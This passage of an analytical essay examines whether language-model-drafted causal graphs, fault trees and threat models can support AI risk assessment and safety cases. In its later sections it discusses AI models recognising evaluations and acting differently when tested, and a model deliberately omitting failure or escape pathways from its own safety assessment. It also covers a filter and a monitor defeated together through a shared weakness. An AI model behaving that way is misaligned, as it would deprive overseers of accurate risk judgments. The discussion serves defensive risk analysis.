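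### What the chain format leaves out

Marx's pipeline gives each node one probability, which applies if any of its parents is active. This works when each cause is enough alone, but many steps need two conditions together. One of the extracted chains is an example:

hospital relies on AI diagnosis → tool meets a new pathogen → systematic misdiagnosis

The misdiagnosis needs both the reliance and the new pathogen. By placing them in a line, the chain implies that relying on the tool brings the pathogen, and that giving up the tool would keep the pathogen away. The accurate graph has an arrow to misdiagnosis from each, but then the "any parent" rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has a 50% chance of relying on the tool, that a new pathogen has a 10% chance of arriving, and that the two together cause systematic misdiagnosis 60% of the time:

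| Chance of misdiagnosis | Correct | "Any parent", probability 0.6 | "Any parent", adjusted to the correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3% | 33% | 3% |
| If no new pathogen arrives | 0% | 30% | 2.7% |
| If the hospital doesn't rely on the tool | 0% | 6% | 0.5% |

Lowering the node's probability to about 0.055 corrects the total but not the effects of interventions. Keeping the pathogen out would prevent all of these misdiagnoses, but the adjusted graph shows a reduction of only 9%. A fault tree handles this case with an AND gate, and an ordinary Bayesian network handles it with a full probability table.

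The format also tends to hide common causes, because each chain starts from a single source and the simulation treats the sources as unrelated. A shortage of public health workers and a shortage of local preparedness funding are separate sources in Marx's graph, though one budget cut could cause both. If each has a 20% chance, both will occur in the simulation 4% of the time, but the true figure is 20% if the same cut always causes both.

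Merging cannot fully solve this, because the pipeline never merges a source with an intermediate step. "Sustained pandemic surge" is a source in one chain, and "Sustained community transmission" is an intermediate step in another. In the graph, the surge therefore begins independently of transmission.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Safety engineers have tested language models on similar work, sometimes against engineers' own analyses. Several of these tests use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers component failures, but also accidents in which every component works as designed and the components interact unsafely. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps:

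1. The engineers list the losses they want to avoid, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft leaving the runway.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback returns.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
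4. They work out scenarios that could lead to the unsafe control actions and hazards.

For example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller might fail to brake during an emergency landing, or might brake during take-off. The finished analysis is a causal structure that runs from scenarios through unsafe control actions and hazards to losses. It grows quickly. Twenty control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore the obvious ones to delegate, but steps 1 and 2 determine what the analysis covers.

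### STPA tests against engineers' work

Raeisdanaei and colleagues delegated only the last two steps of STPA to GPT-4o. They gave the model the losses, the hazards and a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, all from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Raters familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

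The second result is weaker than it looks. The list of hazards for the aircraft's brakes included some from other systems, and 22 of the scenarios concerned those. One was that a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection. The raters accepted all 22, although the study defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system. If they had been marked incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios would count as correct and useful. The study also didn't measure how many unsafe control actions GPT-4o had missed.

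In a separate test, GPT-4o judged which hazards could lead to which losses in five other systems from the handbook. It found every link in the handbook, but for a radiation therapy system, only half of the links it proposed were in the handbook. Some of the extra links were valid ones that the handbook omits, such as the link between needlessly exposing a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to a patient or non-patient.

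Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's results with experts' published lists for a car's emergency brakes and an electricity management system. ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions on the experts' lists when asked for the whole analysis at once, but found all of them and added others when led through the steps one at a time. The best results came when experts also analysed each answer before asking the next question, so those results don't show what ChatGPT can do alone. The lists were also short, with only four entries in the published example for the brakes.

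Models have done worse when asked to define the hazards. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024), a co-author of the handbook gave ChatGPT the book and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a malfunction in the thermal control system, instead of states of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. Thomas needed two hours and 22 rounds of correction to get two acceptable hazards, while a person learning the method usually needs one to three rounds. ChatGPT never found the hazard of the satellite exposing people to harmful emissions. Thomas used simple prompts and a model that is now old, but neither affects his main concern, which is that the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to anyone without training in STPA.

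In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, both failed to apply systems thinking or to build on their own earlier answers.

Similarity scores can hide such problems. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a hazard and operability study, which identifies what could go wrong if conditions in an industrial process depart from the design. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a draft can apparently use the right vocabulary and still get the causes wrong.

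### Applying STPA to the tool

A language model that drafts safety analyses is part of a system that can fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore applied STPA to their own drafting tool. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer in charge. The unsafe control actions include failing to log a request to the model and emailing a report that still contains known errors. The researchers used these to derive eight rules for running such tools, in addition to 21 for writing the analyses.

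They then tested whether language models analysing the tool would arrive at the same rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. However, the prompt already contained the rules, and a program counted a rule as covered if certain keywords appeared. In a single run without the rules in the prompt, the GPT models covered six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can derive the rules on its own.

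The tool's design is more useful to a risk modeller. Once the model has drawn the control structure, ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, that controller gets no entries.

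The models also differed greatly in how much they produced. Given the same instructions for three conventional systems, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. Tetteh and colleagues had no human expert analyses to compare these with, so the longer lists may be more complete or may contain more padding.

### Fault trees and threat models

There is less evidence on fault trees. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes a test in which Microsoft Copilot was asked for a fault tree of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work. Such a system fails if A and B fail, if A and C fail, or if B and C fail. Copilot's tree left out the third combination. If each component independently has a 10% chance of failing, the correct chance of system failure is 2.8%, but Copilot's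 tree gives 1.9%.

A larger collection, *JFTA-Bench* (2026), has 126 fault trees, but experts wrote only three of them from scratch. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest, and experts reviewed them. Testing a model against these trees would therefore partly measure how closely it agrees with the models that drafted them.

Threat models describe how an attacker could harm a system. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, and especially on the threats that experts had found. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), language models usually identified that eavesdropping on a network connection discloses information, but not that it can also lead to spoofing and tampering. A similar mistake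 in a risk model would leave out later steps in a pathway.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Their tool drafts attack trees, which break an attack on a vehicle into steps. In their own evaluation, the tool's trees beat human experts' in six scenarios, particularly on novelty and on how well they matched the vehicle's actual configuration. Security testers also confirmed 11 of its attack paths on real automotive projects. The tool had a detailed description of each system's hardware, software and connections, and could draw on experts' earlier reports.

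Researchers can also score a draft against known flaws instead of an expert's list, which may be incomplete. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications built with 70 deliberate security flaws. Their tool, which uses GPT-5, covered 65 of the flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool. The score did not penalise false alarms, and the 65 includes a result that combined two runs. The result still shows that a recent model can find most of the known problems in a well-described system.

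All these tests score the draft, not the analysis an engineer produces after reading it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that a draft narrows what reviewers look for, because they spend their time checking what is there instead of searching for what is missing. As an invented example, suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model independently finds 50%. Together they would find 85%. If reading the draft first reduces the engineer's own share to 40%, they would find only 70% together, no more than the engineer alone. Siddique's paper is theoretical, so the size of the effect in safety analysis still needs to be measured.

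### No direct comparison for AI risk

No published study seems to have compared an AI risk structure drafted by a language model with one that experts built independently for the same risk. Marx cites a bioterrorism scenario that Luca Righetti built by hand in 2025 but does not compare it with one drafted by a model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used language models in an STPA of a product that also contains language models. It reports that the models used in the analysis were effective at working through the checklist, but that was the researchers' own judgment.

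Analysts in some other fields can check a drafted structure against real accidents. In *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems*, Liang, Meng and Mu (2026) turned a language model's description of how a battery installation functions into a Bayesian network and validated their method on recent accidents. AI risk analysts have no such accidents to check against for the worst harms, so for now they would have to rely on comparison with experts.

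That comparison would need at least two expert teams, since Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees of the same system. Each team and the language model would build a risk model from the same brief without seeing the others' work. Differences between the teams' risk models would show how much disagreement is normal, as differences between clinicians did in *InsightFlow*. Other experts, not told who built each risk model, could then judge whether a pathway that appeared in only one of the risk models was a discovery or a mistake.

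## Which uses a model-drafted structure is fit for

Until somebody makes that comparison, analysts have to decide for each use whether a drafted graph is good enough. They can ask which kind of error would do the most harm, whether a reviewer would catch it, and whether the language model that drafted the graph is independent of the system under assessment. A graph with many false arrows and a few useful ones the analyst hadn't thought of can help someone brainstorm threats, but it is a poor basis for arguing that a system is safe.

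### Threat modelling

In the early stages of threat modelling, the analyst is mostly collecting possible pathways, and a false one wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Suppose a draft contains 60 pathways, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, and 40 turn out to be wrong. The reviewer has spent ten hours on the wrong ones. If the other 20 include two that the experts had not thought of, those ten hours were probably worthwhile.

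A missed pathway does more harm than a spurious one, because nobody will build a defence against it and reviewers are less likely to notice it. A language model is therefore most useful for adding to a list of pathways that people have already made. Even *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, which opposes letting a language model decide on any arrow, accepts that the model can suggest candidates to be evaluated with a statistical score. A threat modeller who has no data for computing a score needs an expert to judge the candidates instead.

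A longer list can still be incomplete, and comparing two lists can hide how much is missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An analyst could try the same with pathways. Suppose experts list 20 pathways, a language model lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is:

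20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The combined list has 23 pathways, so only about two seem to be missing. But the experts and the model have probably learned from many of the same reports. If there are really 40 pathways and the reports discuss only 25, both lists will come from those 25. The overlap will be about the same, but the analyst will have missed 17 pathways instead of two.

For cyberattacks, an analyst can also check the list against the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, or for loss of control over AI systems. Language models may also refuse to answer questions about weapons, as Marx found with the biorisk pipeline. A drafted threat model can add pathways in all these fields, but it can't show that the list is complete.

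### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to show that the remaining ways the system could fail are unlikely enough, so a missing pathway can make its conclusion wrong. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as part of the evidence for a safety case, which organises the models' pathways and estimates into an argument.

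One missing common cause can invalidate that argument. Suppose a company guards against dangerous requests with a filter that checks what users ask and a monitor that checks what the AI system answers. Each fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail against 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks.

Now suppose that both safeguards use the same underlying language model, and that 5% of attacks contain a phrasing that fools it in either role. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so each must fail separately in a share q of the other attacks:

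0.10 = 0.05 + 0.95q, so q ≈ 0.053

P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 0.053

About 5.3% of attacks now get past both safeguards, more than five times the figure in the safety case. Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the problem, because each fails 10% of the time whether or not there is a shared cause. Varying the failure rates probably wouldn't reveal it either, because if the failures were independent, each safeguard would have to fail 23% of the time for the joint rate to reach 5.3%. To find the problem, the company would have to test both safeguards at once with realistic attacks and notice that about five in 100 got through instead of one.

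The mistake also affects what the company does next. If it believes the failures are independent, it will expect a third safeguard of the same kind to cut the joint failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the phrasing also gets past that one, the real rate falls only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Replacing one of the two safeguards with an unrelated one that also fails 10% of the time would cut the rate to 1%.

If a graph omits a weakness that two safeguards share, a reviewer will find evidence for each safeguard but no sign of the weakness. Language models can't be relied on to find it, because their drafts often mishandle common causes. They can still help people look for flaws in a safety case, for example by suggesting what could disable several safeguards at once, but the experts who defend the case should work out its structure themselves.

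### Two developers' safety arguments

Developers have started to make arguments of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on goals that its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1) and that "Threat modeling is sufficient" (Claim 7). A missing pathway would undermine Claim 7 the most. The report's conclusions about the pathways it considers could all be true, and the risk could still be high because of one it leaves out.

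The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the company could misjudge both the model's capabilities and its alignment. Awareness of evaluations is therefore a possible common cause of both sets of test results, and a causal graph of the argument should have an arrow from it to each. An analyst who treated the two sets of results as independent evidence would be too confident.

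Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an evaluation organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities has to be revisited as models improve. Someone who deleted the safeguards from the graph might have reached the same conclusion in July 2026, but perhaps not for a more capable model.

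### When the system under assessment helps with the assessment

A developer could ask its own model to draft the causal graph for a safety case about that model. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about simulated experts, because the models producing the estimates share architectures with the systems under assessment. They warn that as models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become more biased, perhaps strategically.

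A language model may omit a failure because it shares the blind spots of the system it is assessing, or it may detect the failure and deliberately leave it out. Using a model from another company should help more with deliberate omissions than with blind spots that come from shared training text.

How far a model-drafted structure can be trusted depends partly on the source of the danger. If the threat is a criminal who uses an AI system to write fraudulent emails, the drafting model has no obvious stake in the answer, and its mistakes are likely to be ordinary. But an AI system should not decide which escape routes go into the graph when the threat is that the system itself will escape its developer's control.

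Anthropic's report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Reviewing an assessment is different from drafting one, and the section does not show that Claude drafted any of the pathways, but it raises the same question of independence. An objection from the assessed model can be useful because people can check whether it is correct. Its approval is worth much less, and is no evidence if a dangerous model would approve the argument as readily as a safe one.

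Jackson and colleagues published the workshop's discussions in September 2026. The 22 experts who took part were divided on simulated experts. Some were concerned that the approach is new and lacks empirical support, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether it works, because suitable human experts are so scarce. The paper gives no count for either view. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, which uses simulated experts in its own risk models.

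Jackson and colleagues do not think circularity rules out simulated experts altogether, but they recommend testing them rigorously, combining them with other methods and keeping human experts in charge. They also expect policymakers to trust estimates from language models less than those from people, even where the models are equally good. Generalist forecasters with a good record might also stand in for domain experts, but workshop participants doubted that their skill would carry over to highly technical questions about AI.

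Human reviewers also need independence, and enough access to find what an assessment omits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Even with this limited access, they saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

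METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access does not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to expect outside groups simply to verify developers' safety claims. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that others can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A causal graph could make some of these claims more precise, because a reviewer can dispute one arrow at a time. But people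 need to understand why each arrow is there to get that benefit, which is harder if a language model drew the graph.

### Policy analysis

Policy analysts usually want to know which intervention would do the most good. The answer can depend on the direction of a single arrow or on one confounder, and a reviewer may not notice an error in either if the wrong graph is also plausible. An analyst who can't tell which graph is right can still check whether the plausible graphs lead to the same ranking of interventions.

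Two versions of the phishing graph fit the same figures: in one the AI model causes break-ins, and in the other attackers' skill explains the link. Suppose that staff training would halve the number of break-ins, and that faster detection would reduce the share of break-ins that end in harm from 50% to 35%:

| Intervention | Harm if the AI model causes break-ins | Harm if skill explains the link |
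|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Take the AI model away from attackers | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Detect intruders faster | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Train staff | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Training ranks first in both graphs, so the analyst can recommend it without knowing which graph is right. The order of the other two interventions differs between the graphs, so if training is too expensive, the analyst needs evidence about the arrow from capability to break-in before choosing between them. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between models on how interventions rank can matter more for a decision than the accuracy of the models' estimates.

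The alternatives have to include the correct graph, or at least one that gives the same ranking. If a language model drew all of them and left out the same variable each time, the ranking could be stable across them and still be wrong.

### Redrawing an obesity-prevention diagram

*Integrating AI language models in qualitative research* (Jalali and Akhavan, 2024) gives an example of this kind of omission. It revisits a 2019 study in which Jalali and others interviewed people about obesity-prevention programmes in places such as hospitals, daycares and carry-out restaurants. They drew a causal loop diagram from more than 40 interviews. Unlike a DAG, this kind of diagram allows feedback.

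Each arrow in such a diagram has a plus sign if the two variables change in the same direction and a minus sign if they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces a change. For example, support from a hospital's administration makes a programme more effective, which leads to more support. A loop with an odd number of minus signs balances a change. For example, healthier employees may feel less need to take part in a programme, which limits further gains in health.

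Jalali and Akhavan gave GPT-4 the transcripts and asked it first for the important variables, then for the causal links between them and as many feedback loops as possible. They repeated the process in three separate sessions, changing the order of the interviews. GPT-4 found 31 loops, many of them duplicates. The researchers compared these with the original diagram, focusing on loops related to the motivation of the people involved.

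Some of GPT-4's loops matched those in the original study, including the loop about administrative support. GPT-4 also found new loops involving employees, whereas the original study had taken the managers' point of view. In one of these, better health reduces the perceived need to take part. Jalali and Akhavan thought the new loops gave a more detailed picture of the interviews.

GPT-4 also made two kinds of mistake. First, it described one loop inconsistently, starting with time pressure that reduces participation and continuing with health that improves through participation. The researchers could still draw a consistent loop from the description, so a careful reader could correct this. Second, GPT-4 missed erosion, the gradual loss of parts of a programme after an organisation has introduced them, and the feedback loops connected with it.

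An analyst using a diagram that omits erosion could choose the wrong policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital adds four components to its programme each year and loses 40% of the existing ones. The number of components settles at 4 / 0.4 = 10, where gains equal losses. Adding six a year instead of four would raise that to 15, while halving the rate of loss would raise it to 20. Better maintenance is therefore the more effective policy, but the diagram would show it having no effect.

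Some researchers also use a diagram's structure to choose where to intervene. McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying a Systems Map*, looked for leverage points in a diagram of childhood obesity by calculating which variables were most central. This method can't select a variable that the drafter omitted. It may also underrate a variable that the draft lists under two names, because the variable's connections are split between them.

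Jalali and Akhavan don't report how many of the original loops GPT-4 recovered, and they compared its output with a study that one of them had led. GPT-4 is also an old model now, but the evidence on this task is still thin. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 health studies, only one of which used causal loops or related methods. The studies more often tested whether a model could find themes in texts. In one of them, agreement with human researchers exceeded 80% on descriptive themes but was only about 30% on culturally nuanced ones.

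In policy analysis, analysts can use a language model to find alternative graphs and points of view they had not considered. They should still build at least one of the graphs without it, so that the comparison does not depend entirely on the model's output.

### Lower bounds and thresholds

A risk model that covers only some pathways may underestimate the total risk. Workshop participants thought many current methods effectively produce lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound useful for finding the most important pathways or comparing interventions. Setting a threshold or showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound or a worst case.

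Suppose an analyst identifies three independent pathways to a serious incident, with yearly probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. The chance of at least one incident is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 3.5%

If the company's threshold is 3%, the analyst can conclude that the risk exceeds it, since any missing pathway would only add to the total. But if the threshold is 5%, the analyst can't conclude that the risk is below it, because one missing pathway with a probability of 2% would push the total over.

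Even the first conclusion requires that the three pathways are real and that their probabilities are not overestimated. A language model's draft may include false pathways and omit real ones, so its total can be too high or too low and is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Experts can turn the total into something closer to a lower bound by removing the pathways they can't support. They can't get an upper bound in a similar way, because they would have to account for pathways that nobody has listed.

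Some participants doubted whether complex risk models are worthwhile while data are so scarce, because their detail can give a false sense of accuracy. A language model can produce a large graph in minutes, so analysts may be tempted to include more detail than their evidence supports.

### Testing a whole risk model without outcomes

An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. AI risk analysts have no such records, and even near misses are poorly documented. Ordinary cybercrime provides some data, but Jackson and colleagues note that damage estimates vary widely between sources, and that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to estimate how often they would have succeeded without it.

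Workshop participants suggested some partial checks. One is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes each input and sees how much the result moves. If the result hardly moves, an error in that input matters less. Another is to calculate Shapley values, which divide the total among the inputs by averaging what each adds when they enter the calculation in different orders. If the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers, the risk model is at least internally coherent.

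Both checks normally leave the graph unchanged, so they are better at finding fragile numbers than missing causes. In the filter and monitor example, the two failure rates would be equally important no matter which experts supplied them, and the shared weakness would never appear.

Uplift trials can test individual arrows against evidence from outside the graph. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's result with the risk model's estimate before using the result to update the model. The order matters because a trial can't test an estimate that the analyst has already adjusted to fit it.

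The emerging consensus at the workshop was that the field will need several risk models instead of one. Different questions may require different designs: someone deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is precise near that threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one with accurate causal pathways. Comparing models can also show which assumptions matter. If two graphs differ only in whether two safeguards share a weakness, and their estimates are 1% and 5.3%, the analyst knows to investigate whether the safeguards share that weakness.

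Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging combines several forecasts and gives more weight to the models that are likely to predict well. Forecasters can learn those weights because they see the next day's weather, but AI risk analysts have no outcomes from which to calculate weights in the same way. They can report the range of estimates and explain the disagreements. An average would depend on how many graphs of each kind they happened to build, and ten drafts from one language model should not outweigh a graph from a team of experts.

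### A review procedure

The evidence so far suggests a procedure for using drafts while limiting the damage from their errors. Parts of it have some support, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on an AI risk model.

The experts should draw their own graph before they see the language model's draft. The language model then works from the same brief without seeing the experts' graph, and the team compares the two. Siddique argues that a draft narrows what reviewers look for, which supports this order, but the argument is theoretical. Rodrigues and colleagues' workshop participants also drew first and contributed two extra confounders, though the researchers did not compare this with the opposite order.

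The team should then record where each arrow came from and what observation would count against it. For the phishing graph, the record might look like this:

| Arrow | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → break-in | Trial with security testers | Testers with the AI model break in no more often than testers without it |
| Break-in → harm | Incident reports | Companies lose data just as often when nobody has broken in |
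| Defence → harm | Language model's draft, no evidence yet | Break-ins lead to harm equally often at well-defended and poorly defended companies |

The last arrow may be correct, but reviewers can see from the record that they should look for evidence. Someone also has to look up any reference the language model supplies. If nobody can name an observation that would count against an arrow, the team should mark that arrow as resting on argument alone. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues also recommend reporting the language model, its version and the prompts, which would help others repeat the work.

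Workshop participants wanted a similar record of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence and degree of confidence. Such a record lets the risk model's maintainers see which assumptions to reconsider when a developer releases a much more capable model or investigators document a new kind of attack. Nobody has yet shown that keeping one reduces errors in causal graphs.

Someone who has not been checking the draft should review it separately for omissions. This reviewer can look for other causes of the harm, compare the graph with incident reports, and consider what could disable both safeguards in each pair. Murray and colleagues ran a test with falsified probabilities. No similar test of structure seems to exist, but researchers could create one by deleting a few well-supported arrows from a finished graph and counting how many the reviewers restore.

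Finally, the team should repeat the analysis with the doubtful arrows removed, both one at a time and in combination, because a conclusion may hold when either of two arrows is removed but fail when both are. Six doubtful arrows give 2⁶, or 64, versions of the graph, which a computer can easily run. The team should also try reversing arrows whose direction is uncertain and adding any common causes that the search for omissions suggested, since deleting arrows can't reveal what was missing.

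There is better evidence that this last step can matter. Small changes to the graph altered some of the results in Vossler and colleagues' hospital study and in Nagesh and colleagues' Alzheimer's test. Neither study tested whether rerunning an analysis leads people to make better decisions. But if a safety case holds only when one doubtful arrow is present, its writers should say so and look for evidence about the arrow before anyone relies on the conclusion.
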